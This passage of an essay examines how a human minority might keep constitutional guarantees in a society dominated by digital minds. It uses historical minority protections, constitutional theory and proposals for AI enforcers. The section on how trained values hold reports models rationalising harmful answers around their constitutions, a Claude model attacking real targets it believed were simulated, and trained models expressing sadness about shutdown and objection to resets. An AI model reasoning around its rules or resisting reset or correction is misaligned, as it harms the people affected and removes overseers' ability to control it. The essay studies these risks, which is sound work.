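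| White Zimbabweans | 3% | 20% of Assembly seats | Unanimity for seven years | 1980–1987 | Parliament abolished the seats when protection lapsed |
| Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats | 50%, 31% and 15% | Equal seats, vetoes | Each group can block amendments | Since 1995 | Still in force, though a court found it discriminatory |
| Kanaks | 41% | Restricted electoral roll | French constitution | Since 1998, stricter from 2007 | France widened the roll slightly in 2026 |

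Five countries are too few for firm conclusions, especially as the possible causes occur together. Bosnian Serbs have territory, police and a friendly neighbouring state, so it is unclear which matters most. But the table suggests that a guarantee's legal strength matters little. Cyprus's guarantee had the most rigid text but lasted the shortest time, while the Kanaks rely on a constitution that other people can amend.

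Both surviving guarantees are in places where no community has a large local majority. Kanaks outnumber every other community in New Caledonia. Bosniaks are only about half of Bosnia's population, which may help protect the Croats, even though Croats are a smaller minority than the Turkish Cypriots were. The three groups that lost their guarantees each faced a much larger community that controlled parliament. Humans would begin in a position like the Kanaks' and, if the digital population kept growing, end up with a smaller share of the population than white Zimbabweans had.

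Outside guarantors helped most where they were present in the country and wanted the same thing. Bosnia had foreign troops and an official with power over local politicians. Cyprus had three guarantors, but Greece and Turkey each supported one side, and Britain was unwilling to fight either. Britain was also once a guarantor in the Cape, because the 1909 Act required the governor-general to refer changes in the House of Assembly's franchise to London. But Britain gave up its control over South African laws in the early 1930s and had no part in the decision to remove African voters a few years later.

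A group's ability to resist also mattered. Turkish Cypriots and Bosnian Serbs had armed men and territory they could defend. Kanaks had no army, but they could close roads and make the territory very expensive to govern, and France withdrew its amendment after the riots. The Coloured voters had white allies who marched and went to court, but the government could enforce its new law with little difficulty. Treating violence as a safeguard would be a mistake, though, because it destroyed the shared state in Cyprus and left New Caledonia much poorer.

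Wealth gave weaker protection, though it probably helps explain why English speakers kept their language rights in South Africa and why Mugabe left white farmers alone for so long. But the farms were also the most valuable thing his government could seize when it needed support. Financial dependence also weakens a group. In September 2026 the French state promised New Caledonia more than 60 billion Pacific francs, about €500 million, for 2026 and 2027 (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Un nouveau contrat financier 2027-2031 conclu d’ici la fin de l’année* (2026)). A territory that needs such sums can't easily refuse the state that provides them, and humans living on transfers from a digital economy would have the same difficulty.

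The majority's own interest seems to best explain how soon it attacked these guarantees. White seats in Zimbabwe did not prevent Mugabe from governing, and he waited seven years to abolish them. In South Africa, the National Party could lose seats because of the Coloured vote, and it attacked that vote within three years of taking office. Turkish Cypriot members blocked the tax laws in 1961, and Makarios proposed ending their vetoes two years later. So a share of power is in most danger when it is large enough to be useful. A digital majority would have less reason to attack a human veto limited to a few vital guarantees than one that covered budgets or foreign policy. Even a limited veto might not be safe, since India ended its princes' guaranteed payments although they obstructed nobody.

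### Where humans would differ

History partly explains what happened to these groups. White Zimbabweans had ruled the country and fought a war to keep it, and many Greek Cypriots associated the Turkish minority with three centuries of Ottoman rule. The Kanaks have a stronger claim because France colonised them. Humans would resemble both kinds of group. Like the Kanaks, they were there first, but they would also have built, owned and perhaps mistreated the minds that later outnumbered them. How digital citizens remembered that period could affect whether they saw a human chamber as protection for a weaker group or as a privilege kept by their former masters.

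None of these groups faced a majority that could copy itself. Turkish Cypriots were 18% of the population in 1960, and their 30% of the seats gave each of them about twice the representation of a Greek Cypriot. That ratio could change only as fast as people were born or moved. In the earlier example, where humans keep a third of the seats alongside a trillion digital minds, a human vote counts about 62 times as much as a digital one, and further copying would raise that figure. Zimbabwe's 21-to-1 ratio lasted seven years under a rule that everyone knew was temporary. A restricted electoral roll like New Caledonia's would avoid unequal votes, but it would have to exclude nearly all of the digital population, whereas New Caledonia's excluded about a fifth of voters.

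Most of these minorities also had powerful allies abroad. Turkey could land an army in Cyprus, and Serbia and Croatia had signed the Dayton agreement. Humans could have such allies only while some states still had human majorities and the strength to help. That might be true for a while if countries enfranchised digital minds at different times. A state with mostly human voters could then make trade or access to energy conditional on how other countries treated humans. But its economy would grow more slowly than those of neighbours that admitted digital workers, and as its share of the world economy shrank, it would become less able to protect humans elsewhere.

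## Why a majority might keep a promise it could break

Every constitutional guarantee depends on people who could break it. A self-enforcing guarantee lasts because those people are better off keeping it. If humans could arrange one, a digital majority's control of parliament, the courts and the police would matter much less.

James Madison doubted that written rights alone could restrain a majority. In *The Federalist 48* (February 1788), he called the written limits on each branch of government "parchment barriers" and complained that state legislatures kept crossing them. That October, he applied the phrase to rights in a letter to Thomas Jefferson, writing that Virginians had violated their bill of rights whenever it conflicted with popular opinion. He thought that if most Virginians belonged to one sect, they would set up an official church despite a recent law against it.

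Madison reasoned that under a king, the people are stronger than the ruler, so a charter of rights can serve as a signal that unites them against him. In a republic, the majority holds both political and physical power, so a minority has no stronger force to appeal to. Madison still saw some use in a bill of rights, partly because people might gradually absorb its principles and restrain themselves. But Roger Sherman, another framer of the US Constitution, thought a bill of rights restrained a government only for a brief "honeymoon" unless the rulers had their own reason to keep it.

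### What holds powerful people back

In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why powerful people obey constitutions. He does not accept that courts force them to, because that would not explain why people with soldiers obey judges. Madison's solution was to design institutions that let threatened groups protect themselves. Levinson points out that this works only if the people whom the constitution puts in power want what it protects, and their opponents cannot rearrange the institutions that put them there.

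A human power share easily meets the first condition, since most humans want to protect humans. The second is much harder to meet. Levinson discusses a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite facing revolution gives the poor the vote because the poor would not believe a mere promise of redistribution. He asks why, once the poor have gone home, the elite would find it harder to abolish elections than to cancel the redistribution. Similarly, if humans were too weak to defend their incomes, it is unclear how they would defend the chamber meant to protect those incomes.

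Levinson argues that institutions can become hard to remove. Rival groups may accept an election result they dislike because fighting over it would be worse for them. A governing party may respect limits on its power because it expects to be in opposition one day, though a digital majority would have little reason to fear losing power to humans. Some policies also create their own defenders. Tax relief on mortgages, for example, enriches homeowners and lenders, who then lobby to keep it. A guaranteed human income could gain defenders in the same way, because digital firms that grew food or ran hospitals for humans would lose their customers if it ended.

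Levinson also suggests why institutions might outlast particular policies. An institution affects many decisions in ways nobody can fully predict, so a group that loses under it now may benefit later. A human chamber would lack much of this protection because everyone would know whom it favoured.

In a published reply to Levinson, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz argues that people may obey a constitution partly because they believe they ought to, a motive he says Levinson overlooks. Shulman and Bostrom observe that societies already support minorities at considerable expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Moral belief might protect humans when self-interest did not, but it could also work against them. India's Parliament, for example, ended the princes' payments in the name of equality.

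### How citizens can restrain a government

Madison's idea that a charter can unite people against a king has a modern counterpart in game theory. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a government faces two groups, A and B, and each round has three steps:

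1. The government either respects both groups' rights or takes something worth 3 from one or both of them.
2. Each group decides whether to resist, which costs it 1.
3. If both groups resist, the seizure fails and the government falls. Otherwise the seizure succeeds.

If the government takes only from B, B gives in, because resisting by itself would raise its loss from 3 to 4. A could rescue B by resisting too, but A would lose 1 and gain nothing. In a single round, the government can therefore safely take from either group.

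If the rounds continue indefinitely, A has a reason to help B, because B can offer to defend A for as long as A defends B. Giving up 1 now is worthwhile for A if it prevents repeated losses of 3. A government that expects both groups to resist will leave both alone, so neither has to resist. But the game has other stable outcomes. In one, the government gives A a third of whatever it takes from B, and the government and A exploit B forever.

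The groups must also agree on what counts as a violation. A constitution helps by drawing a line in advance that everyone can recognise. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) calls this line a focal point. Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had tolerated royal attacks on their Whig rivals until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties then united against him, and the Declaration of Rights listed royal abuses that both would oppose in future.

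In a largely digital society, A could be a digital faction and B the humans. The faction would then defend humans only if it might need their help later. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) presents a related model with many citizens, in which protests remove a ruler only if enough people join. If it took 10% of citizens to bring down a government and humans were less than 1% of them, a digital faction could find more useful allies than humans.

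Digital factions might still defend humans, because a government that could rob the weakest citizens might rob a weak digital faction next. A rule against taking anyone's property is also easier to police than a rule with exceptions. In Fearon's model, citizens who know only how the ruler treats them personally cannot tell whether enough others have a grievance, so nobody protests. Elections on known dates solve this, because everyone notices if one does not take place. Drafters could make violations similarly visible by requiring a payment to every human on the same day each year.

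Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, argue that every successful constitution limits what people stand to lose when their opponents win power, because powerful losers may otherwise turn to force. In their account, rules that constrain majorities make a constitution more stable when they protect groups able to disrupt it, so the theory mainly predicts protection for those groups. Such stability is fairly rare. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years.

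Before the American Civil War, the United States admitted slave and free states in roughly equal numbers, which gave slaveholders a veto in the Senate. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes how eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded after this balance failed and Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 election. The balance had protected slaveholders, who could break up the country, but it did nothing for the people they enslaved. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Sonia Mittal and Weingast describe the democracy that re-emerged after the war as self-enforcing for white men. A constitution can be stable while failing everyone who lacks the power to upset it, and humans might eventually lack that power.

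### Why a weakening group distrusts promises

Humans would know in advance that their power was going to decline. Fearon described the problem this creates in *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998), using the case of a new state where an ethnic minority must either fight for independence now or accept the majority's rule. If the minority accepts, the majority builds up its army and police, and the minority's chance of winning a later fight falls. The majority can promise generous terms, but nothing will make it keep them once the minority is weak.

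Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each side loses 15 if they fight. The minority has a 60% chance of winning everything now but only 10% later. If it fights now, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45, and the majority 40 − 15 = 25. Both would do better with a 55–45 split in the minority's favor. But later the minority would expect 10 − 15 = −5 from fighting, so the majority could give it nothing without provoking a war. A minority that foresees this will fight now, even though both sides prefer the compromise. Fearon applied the argument to the Serbs of Croatia, who took up arms in 1991 as Croatia became independent.

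Humans who expected to become a minority might fight it by refusing digital minds the vote or shutting them down while humans still could. Digital minds that expected this would have a reason to act first. A credible guarantee to humans would protect both sides, because humans would feel less need to use their power before they lost it.

The danger is greatest when power shifts quickly. If humans weakened slowly, they could see whether the majority kept its early promises and respond while they still had some strength. In Caviola and Saad's median forecasts, the digital population grows a thousandfold in five years. Growth that fast would leave little time to respond, which is another argument for limiting copying. Humans could also ask for assets that would remain useful after they lost political power. A power station and a food supply under human control would be safer than a promise of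 annual payments, though a strong enough majority could seize the station and the food supply too.

### Hanson's argument from shared law

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, and later in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by emulations, he argues that humans should worry less about whether digital minds share human values and more about whether both share the same laws. Digital minds would need property and contract law to deal with each other. If humans held their assets under the same law, a government that seized those assets would make digital owners worry about losing their own. Hanson compares humans in such an economy to retirees, whom younger workers could easily overpower but do not rob.

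Hanson's argument does not require digital minds to like humans or need their work. Its weakness in a democracy is that a majority can change the law. He acknowledged in the 2009 post that a country might worry about large numbers of newcomers voting to overturn its laws.

The comparison with retirees also makes humans' prospects look better than they are. Workers have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves, and retirees vote in large numbers. Few designed digital minds would have human parents or expect to become human.

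Digital minds might, however, expect to become obsolete. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead owners to frequently erase older minds and run newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. Wages might also fall too low for obsolete minds to survive on. A digital mind that was up to date this year could soon be almost as uncompetitive as a human, so it would benefit from a law that protected property owners however little they produced. This seems a better basis for Hanson's argument than the fate of today's retirees, but it works only if digital minds own property. If companies own them and delete them at will, there is no such law to protect humans as well.

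### When seizure would pay

A purely self-interested majority keeps a guarantee if

*G* < *R* + *W*,

where *G* is its gain from seizing what humans own, *R* is the expected cost of human resistance, and *W* is the expected cost of weaker law for everyone else. The terms can all be fractions of the world's resources. If humans own a share *s*, then *G* = *s*. If there is a chance *q* that the precedent spreads to digital owners, who would then lose a fraction *L* of what they have through lower investment and more conflict, then *W* = (1 − *s*)*qL*.

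This lets us compare Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans keep 0.01% of resources, with the share of roughly 10% that they considered three years later. Suppose humans cannot resist at all, so *R* is zero, and digital owners would lose 1% of their resources if the law weakened generally.

| Chance that the precedent spreads | Expected cost of seizing a 0.01% share | Expected cost of seizing a 10% share |
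|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the precedent has a 50% chance of spreading, a majority that seizes the smaller share can expect to lose 50 times what it gains. Seizing the larger share would bring in 22 times the expected loss. The majority would leave a 10% share alone only if it expected to lose more than a ninth of its own resources by seizing it. The 1% figure is invented, but whatever figure replaces it, the expected loss needed to deter seizure is over a thousand times as large for the larger share as for the smaller one.

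A small share need not leave humans poor. In an economy 10,000 times as large as today's, 0.01% would equal all of today's world output. A guarantee fixed in real terms, such as enough food, housing and medicine for every human, would be even safer, because it would become a smaller fraction of the economy as the economy grew. A fixed percentage would remain just as tempting for the majority to take, while any resistance humans could offer would probably matter less and less.

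The calculation is too optimistic because it treats the majority as a single owner. Suppose a digital faction with 1% of the world's resources could take the whole 0.01% for itself. It would gain 1% of its own wealth and, even with a 50% chance that the precedent spread, expect to lose only half a percent. The other digital owners would only lose, so they would have good reason to stop the faction, but they would face Weingast's coordination problem. The majority might also break its promise on principle rather than for money, as India's Parliament did with the princes.

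### Confining the precedent to humans

The last row of the table is the most serious problem for Hanson's argument. If digital owners are certain that only humans are at risk, *q* is zero, and without human resistance even a 0.01% share is worth taking. It might be easy to make them certain with a law that took property only from biological humans, which would alarm hardly any digital minds. A law that took property from unproductive owners would alarm every digital mind that expected to become obsolete.

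Governments have confined precedents in this way before. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, who needed a title from the government. American courts protected settlers' property while the government drove Native peoples off theirs, and settlers went on buying and building. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the seizure of white-owned farms hurt the wider economy, partly because banks could no longer accept much of the farmland as security for loans.

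Humans could make their property harder to single out by owning shares in the same funds as digital investors, on the same registers and under the same contracts. A government would then have to identify the human owners before it could expropriate them, and strong financial privacy would make them harder to identify. The courts would also have to set aside rules that digital investors relied on every day.

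This advice conflicts with much of what a drafter of entrenched human rights would want. If a clause protects humans by name, a hostile majority can see that repealing it would affect no one else. Digital citizens would have something to lose if the clause instead protected every citizen's property, or every citizen's subsistence according to need. Reserved seats are the hardest case, because digital voters would have no seats of their own at risk if they abolished the human ones. That might change if several digital minorities also had seats or vetoes, since each would then have a reason to oppose the first abolition.

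### If states no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that humans could keep even a small share. It argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Governments need taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers, so they have to educate people, keep them healthy and secure some degree of consent. AI that did all of this work would remove that dependence. Competing governments and firms would have reasons to replace humans one job at a time, even if no AI rebelled.

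Research on oil-rich states offers some evidence, because a government funded by oil revenue needs less from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this ten years later. They followed individual countries over long periods and did not find that growing reliance on resources made governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one, which gives some support to building institutions before citizens lose their leverage. But Norway's officials, soldiers and voters are all still Norwegians, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state can manage without its people.

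The argument also casts doubt on the protections that Weingast and Hanson rely on. Opponents can unite against a confiscation because it is obvious. Humans might instead lose their position through higher land prices, new energy taxes and slowly falling returns on their assets, with every step lawful and none clearly a violation. Digital owners would then see no precedent that threatened their own property. A guarantee based on what humans could buy would catch such a decline better than one that only prohibited expropriation.

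Humans could also lose their leverage well before any digital mind had a vote. If they waited to negotiate guarantees until a digital majority was imminent, they might have little left to offer except citizenship.

### What leverage humans could keep

Humans might keep physical control of some chip factories, power stations and data centres. This would give them bargaining power as long as digital minds could not build or run replacements. Threatening to cut the power would be risky, because it would give digital minds a strong reason to take over the supply. This bargaining power would also be temporary, since robots could eventually build and maintain such facilities.

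Human votes would matter when digital citizens disagreed. Eight billion humans voting together could decide the result of an election with a trillion digital votes, but only if the digital vote split more closely than 50.4 to 49.6. Humans might get more from a standing alliance with one digital party, offering money and reliable votes in return for protection. Their property could help pay for such alliances, but it is a poor last line of defence because a hostile majority would seize it.

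Personal ties could last longer than any of these. Emulated people would have biological relatives and might think of themselves as human. Some designed minds would have worked with humans for decades or grown up in human families. These minds would be voters and officials within the digital majority, so humans would have defenders even if they had little power of their own. But copying other minds could quickly reduce them to a tiny share of the electorate. Newer minds might never have met a human, and might not care about the guarantee unless their builders had designed them to.

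## Using AI systems to enforce a permanent guarantee

Builders could design digital minds to care about human guarantees, or build separate AI systems only to enforce those guarantees. Every constitution so far has depended on people who may stop wanting to carry it out, and both proposals address that weakness. If either worked, entrenchment could become durable for the first time.

### Supportive voters or dedicated enforcers

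Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives, want to uphold protections for humans, and would pass that wish on to any successors they design. Like any other voters, they could change the law, but they would rarely want to. Shulman and Bostrom think builders might do this with a "light touch", adding a preference for respecting the older human population without causing the mind inner conflict or restricting how it lives its life. Whether it is permissible to engineer someone's consent in this way is a separate question.

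The arrangement lasts only while the supporters keep their majority. Suppose 99% of digital minds support the guarantee and double every year, while the other 1% double every six months. The opponents would have two-thirds of the digital vote in under eight years. Imperfect inheritance would also erode support, but more slowly. If each new generation kept the commitment in 99% of cases, and nobody corrected the losses, half of all digital minds would lack it after 69 generations, or about 35 years at two generations a year. Engineered support therefore needs limits on copying, as a voting cap does, and control over how builders train new minds.

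Dedicated enforcers would not need to win votes. Bostrom and Shulman call them "treaty bots" because rival parties could build them to enforce an agreement, but exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could also enforce a constitution. Bostrom and Shulman think such a mind would often need at least human-level intelligence. Unlike an ordinary contract, it can apply terms that require judgement, such as "enough for a dignified life". If a digital majority voted to stop paying humans a subsistence income, engineered support for the guarantee would already have failed, but enforcers could still make the treasury pay.

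Humans and digital minds would both have to trust the AI systems enforcing the guarantee. The two sides could build these systems together and make them transparent, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. As an alternative, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated side design the systems and the more sophisticated side inspect them. Humans would probably be the designers, and they would have to start early, because this method fails if the designers cannot build anything capable enough.

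### How values could last for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say little about whether anyone will attempt such preservation.

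Their argument starts from a limit of writing, which preserves an author's words but not the author's judgement. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about new technology, for example. Founders could leave behind emulations of themselves, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them, to answer such questions. Copying errors are easy to control, because a computer can store the same data several times and use the version found in most copies. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of being wrong at a given point in the data, the majority of three copies would be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven about once in two billion. Keeping copies in many places would protect the data from any local disaster.

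The enforcers must also pursue the goals the founders intended. Getting an AI system to pursue its builders' goals is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution would face an easier version, because its enforcers need not be smarter than humans, or outperform unaligned systems if the institution can ban those. Small differences from the founders' values might not matter either. The institution could also spend years testing each design in simulated crises and studying its internal workings.

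Even an aligned enforcer's values could change without any hardware error, because it has to learn about the world and learning might alter them. The proposed remedy is to restore a saved state. In a difficult case, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original judge, tell them only what they needed to know, and give each the arguments in a different order. The copies would then debate and vote. Enforcers doing routine work would often return to a tested state, under supervisors with less exposure to whatever might have changed them.

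Voting among copies of an AI system removes random errors but not shared ones. If an argument misleads every copy in the same way, they will all agree on the wrong answer. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could keep such arguments away from its enforcers and choose a safe default instead. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. That might well work, but a society that halted either to protect its human minority would lose far more than it would spend on feeding them.

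The last step is to defend the institution. Once AGI could do the work of soldiers, officials and power-station engineers, opponents could not bring the institution down by refusing to work, and it could watch anyone who might attack it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI watcher for every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the world's output. They expect falling prices to make this affordable, and think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

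William MacAskill summarizes the plan in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would align an AGI with a constitution, put military and police robots under that constitution, store copies of the AGI widely, and reload the original to check later versions. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

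The argument depends mainly on someone having solved alignment, at least for human-level systems, and on the institution having uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues regard their claims about storage and defence as solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift because they cannot rule out every cause of drift. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, which even a completely stagnant civilisation could achieve. A guarantee for humans would be valuable even if it lasted only a few centuries, so doubts about longer periods matter little here.

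### Which past failures this would prevent

Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past governments to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion. Enforcers that never died would solve the problem of succession, but this may help less than expected. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

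AI enforcers would help most where officials disobeyed a constitution or majorities replaced its judges. They would help less where a majority followed only the literal wording of the rules, and not at all where funding ran out.

| Earlier failure | Would AI enforcers have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| El Salvador's legislature dismissed the constitutional judges | Yes, if the legislature could not replace or retrain the enforcers |
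| Niger's president ignored a court ruling and held his referendum | Yes, if the police and army obeyed the enforcers |
| South Africa's government enlarged the Senate to reach two-thirds | Only if they applied the rule's purpose as well as its words |
| Cyprus's Supreme Court let the state function without its Turkish members | Only if the founders had decided what an emergency permits |
| Social rights did not protect Greeks and Portuguese in the financial crisis | No, unless they also controlled enough resources |
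| Turkey invaded Cyprus | No, unless they were stronger than the invader |

The South African case shows how much an enforcer's instructions matter. An enforcer that followed the exact words of the 1909 Act would have accepted the removal of Coloured voters, as ten of the eleven judges did. One that followed the Act's purpose would have blocked it, but would also have had the kind of wide discretion Indian judges claimed when they announced the basic structure doctrine.

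### How well trained values hold today

Today's language models are far from the enforcers that Finnveden and colleagues describe, but experiments on them show which kinds of change are hardest to prevent.

Models have become better at keeping to a goal under pressure. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) found that every agent they tested drifted to some extent over long tasks with competing goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They told agents to maximise a fund's profits in a simulated stock market, while news and messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, every model kept almost perfectly to its goal for 30 rounds. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many of them drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently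 across the tests. An AI enforcer that had been reset might also drift if it read a corrupted predecessor's records.

An AI enforcer's notes could also carry drift in its views past a reset. Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, had models from three companies summarise documents in 3,680 sessions. In half of these, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explanation. The models then expressed slightly less faith in the system's legitimacy, a shift of about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future versions of themselves. Fresh copies that read notes from the tedious sessions showed the same shift, although their own work was easy. The survey answers may only have been role-play, and some models seemed to realise they were in a study. Still, enforcers would do plenty of repetitive work and would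 need some record of past cases.

Deliberate retraining is a much more serious threat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution that told it to avoid harm and be honest, among other rules. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal.

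The model with the constitution also produced reasoning that its rules did not apply in 92% of its harmful answers, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the other model. Reminding the trained model of its constitution did not restore its refusals. The Honduran judges similarly reasoned their way around a term limit they were supposed to enforce in 2015. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind could be one factor in recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets because its reasoning had concluded that they were simulated.

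How easily retraining removes a value depends on the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, could remove the preference however strong it was. Other methods left more of it in place, and some could not restore balance from certain starting points. Preferences also passed to smaller models trained on the first model's output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. Either support for the human guarantee or hostility to it could spread to new minds in this way.

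*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values early and that later training on people's preferences changes them little. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, but that behaviour learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is far more robust. Builders who want a commitment to last would therefore do better to train it in at the start.

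The commitment may also last longer if it fits with the enforcer's other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model separately on 64 sets of six values, then inserted messages that contradicted them. Models with more coherent sets tended to keep to their values better, with a correlation of 0.43. This suggests that concern for humans might last longer as part of a general concern for vulnerable minorities than as an isolated rule. But Khursheed and colleagues found that constitutions that gave reasons for their rules survived about as well as one that gave none.

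Training can also produce desires that nobody intended. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) discusses work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models to claim to be conscious. The models also began to express sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy and lasting memory, though the training text mentioned none of these. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. Still, an enforcer that came to value its memories might object to the resets meant to keep it loyal.

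Overall, spontaneous drift seems to be becoming less of a problem, but people who control a model's training can still change its values with fairly few resources. Even if an institution froze its AI enforcers so that they never learned anything permanently, someone would still be physically able to retrain or replace them.

### Who interprets and who updates

Whoever controls the training of AI systems that enforce a permanent guarantee would be the real sovereign. In H.L.A. Hart's theory, a constitution is law because officials accept it. If the officials are AI systems, their acceptance depends on the people who train them.

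Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, instructing it to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic. Shortly afterwards, in January 2026, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall objected in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) that the document is not a constitution, because Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". Anthropic could retrain Claude to believe that anything the company did was ethical. Hall compares the document to the rule of Frederick the Great, the tolerant eighteenth-century king of Prussia, whose successors had no obligation to share his values.

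Hall wants amendments to go through a process that the developer does not control, with an outside body able to punish violations. As a first step, he proposes an external board of five to seven members that could delay any release for 90 days. But developers have a good reason to keep some power to rewrite, because their models may have unnoticed flaws, and a model that nobody could correct would keep them.

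Using an AI system to enforce the guarantee permanently makes this dilemma worse. The guarantee is only as reliable as whoever can update the system, and if nobody can, any mistake in the guarantee is permanent.

If the digital majority alone controlled updates, the enforcers would be no more reliable than an ordinary statute. Sole human control would give humans far more power than a reserved chamber would, because they would control the police of the whole society. Requiring separate approval from humans and digital citizens for any update would be better, but this is a group-consent rule enforced by machines and has the same weaknesses as other group-consent rules.

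Even if nobody updated the enforcers, they would have to interpret the guarantee in new cases, such as whether an uploaded person still qualifies for it. Finnveden and colleagues would leave such questions to the stored judge, and they list signs that the judge has drifted. One sign is a verdict that depends on the order of the arguments. Another is that an earlier version of the judge, given a fair summary of the new reasoning, would be confident that it broke a rule that was never meant to be broken. This second test would catch judges who gradually stopped caring about humans, but it might also reject a real moral discovery.

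Whoever briefs the AI judge would also have some influence over the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies of the judge could discuss how to brief other copies. This would help against a biased clerk, but not against a government that controlled all the computers.

### If the majority builds its own systems

A digital majority that could not change the enforcers might build stronger ones of its own. Under MacAskill's plan, the enforcers would therefore watch for and stop any attempt to create military or police AI that is not loyal to the constitution. They could do this only if they began with a decisive advantage, so humans would have to install them before digital minds controlled much of the economy.

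The enforcers would then have to keep that advantage. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing. The institution would therefore have to stay at the frontier of AI technology, perhaps by prohibiting anything better. In a mostly digital society, this could mean forbidding citizens to improve their own minds beyond what the enforcers could understand. Even digital citizens who had no objection to feeding humans would have a strong reason to get rid of the enforcers.

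A very large digital population would also make enforcement harder. Finnveden and colleagues expect loyal AI systems to far outnumber humans and any disloyal AI, but that would no longer hold if there were a trillion digital citizens with minds of their own. Assigning one guard to each would make half of all digital minds guards. Watching only chip factories, weapons and rocket launches would take fewer guards. Launches matter because, as Bostrom and Shulman note, a society with access to resources in space could quickly grow much larger than one without it.

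One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asked whether several AI institutions with conflicting values would compete until natural selection decided the outcome. They might not if territory were much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this defensive advantage could produce a permanent balance of power, though past periods of strong defence were temporary. Human enforcers could then hold a small territory or share of resources without ruling anyone else.

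Enforcers could also be useful without being invincible. They would make human property harder to seize, and if humans owned only 0.01% of the world's resources, fairly modest defences might deter a self-interested majority. Such defences would not protect humans for millions of years, but they seem more achievable than giving enforcers uncontested dominance, and much less dangerous for everyone else.

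### The same method would entrench a tyranny

These methods would work whatever the constitution contains. Bostrom and Shulman list both minority rights and "tyrannical rule" among the things copied minds could enforce. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A dictator could also design a population that sincerely approved of the regime and so needed no surveillance.

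An AI force strong enough to protect humans from a trillion digital voters would also be strong enough to rule both. If a small group seized control of updates to the AI systems, it would have far more power than a captured court, which still needs other people to carry out its rulings. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore allow autonomous AI security forces only under the joint control of several groups, with active precautions against coups.

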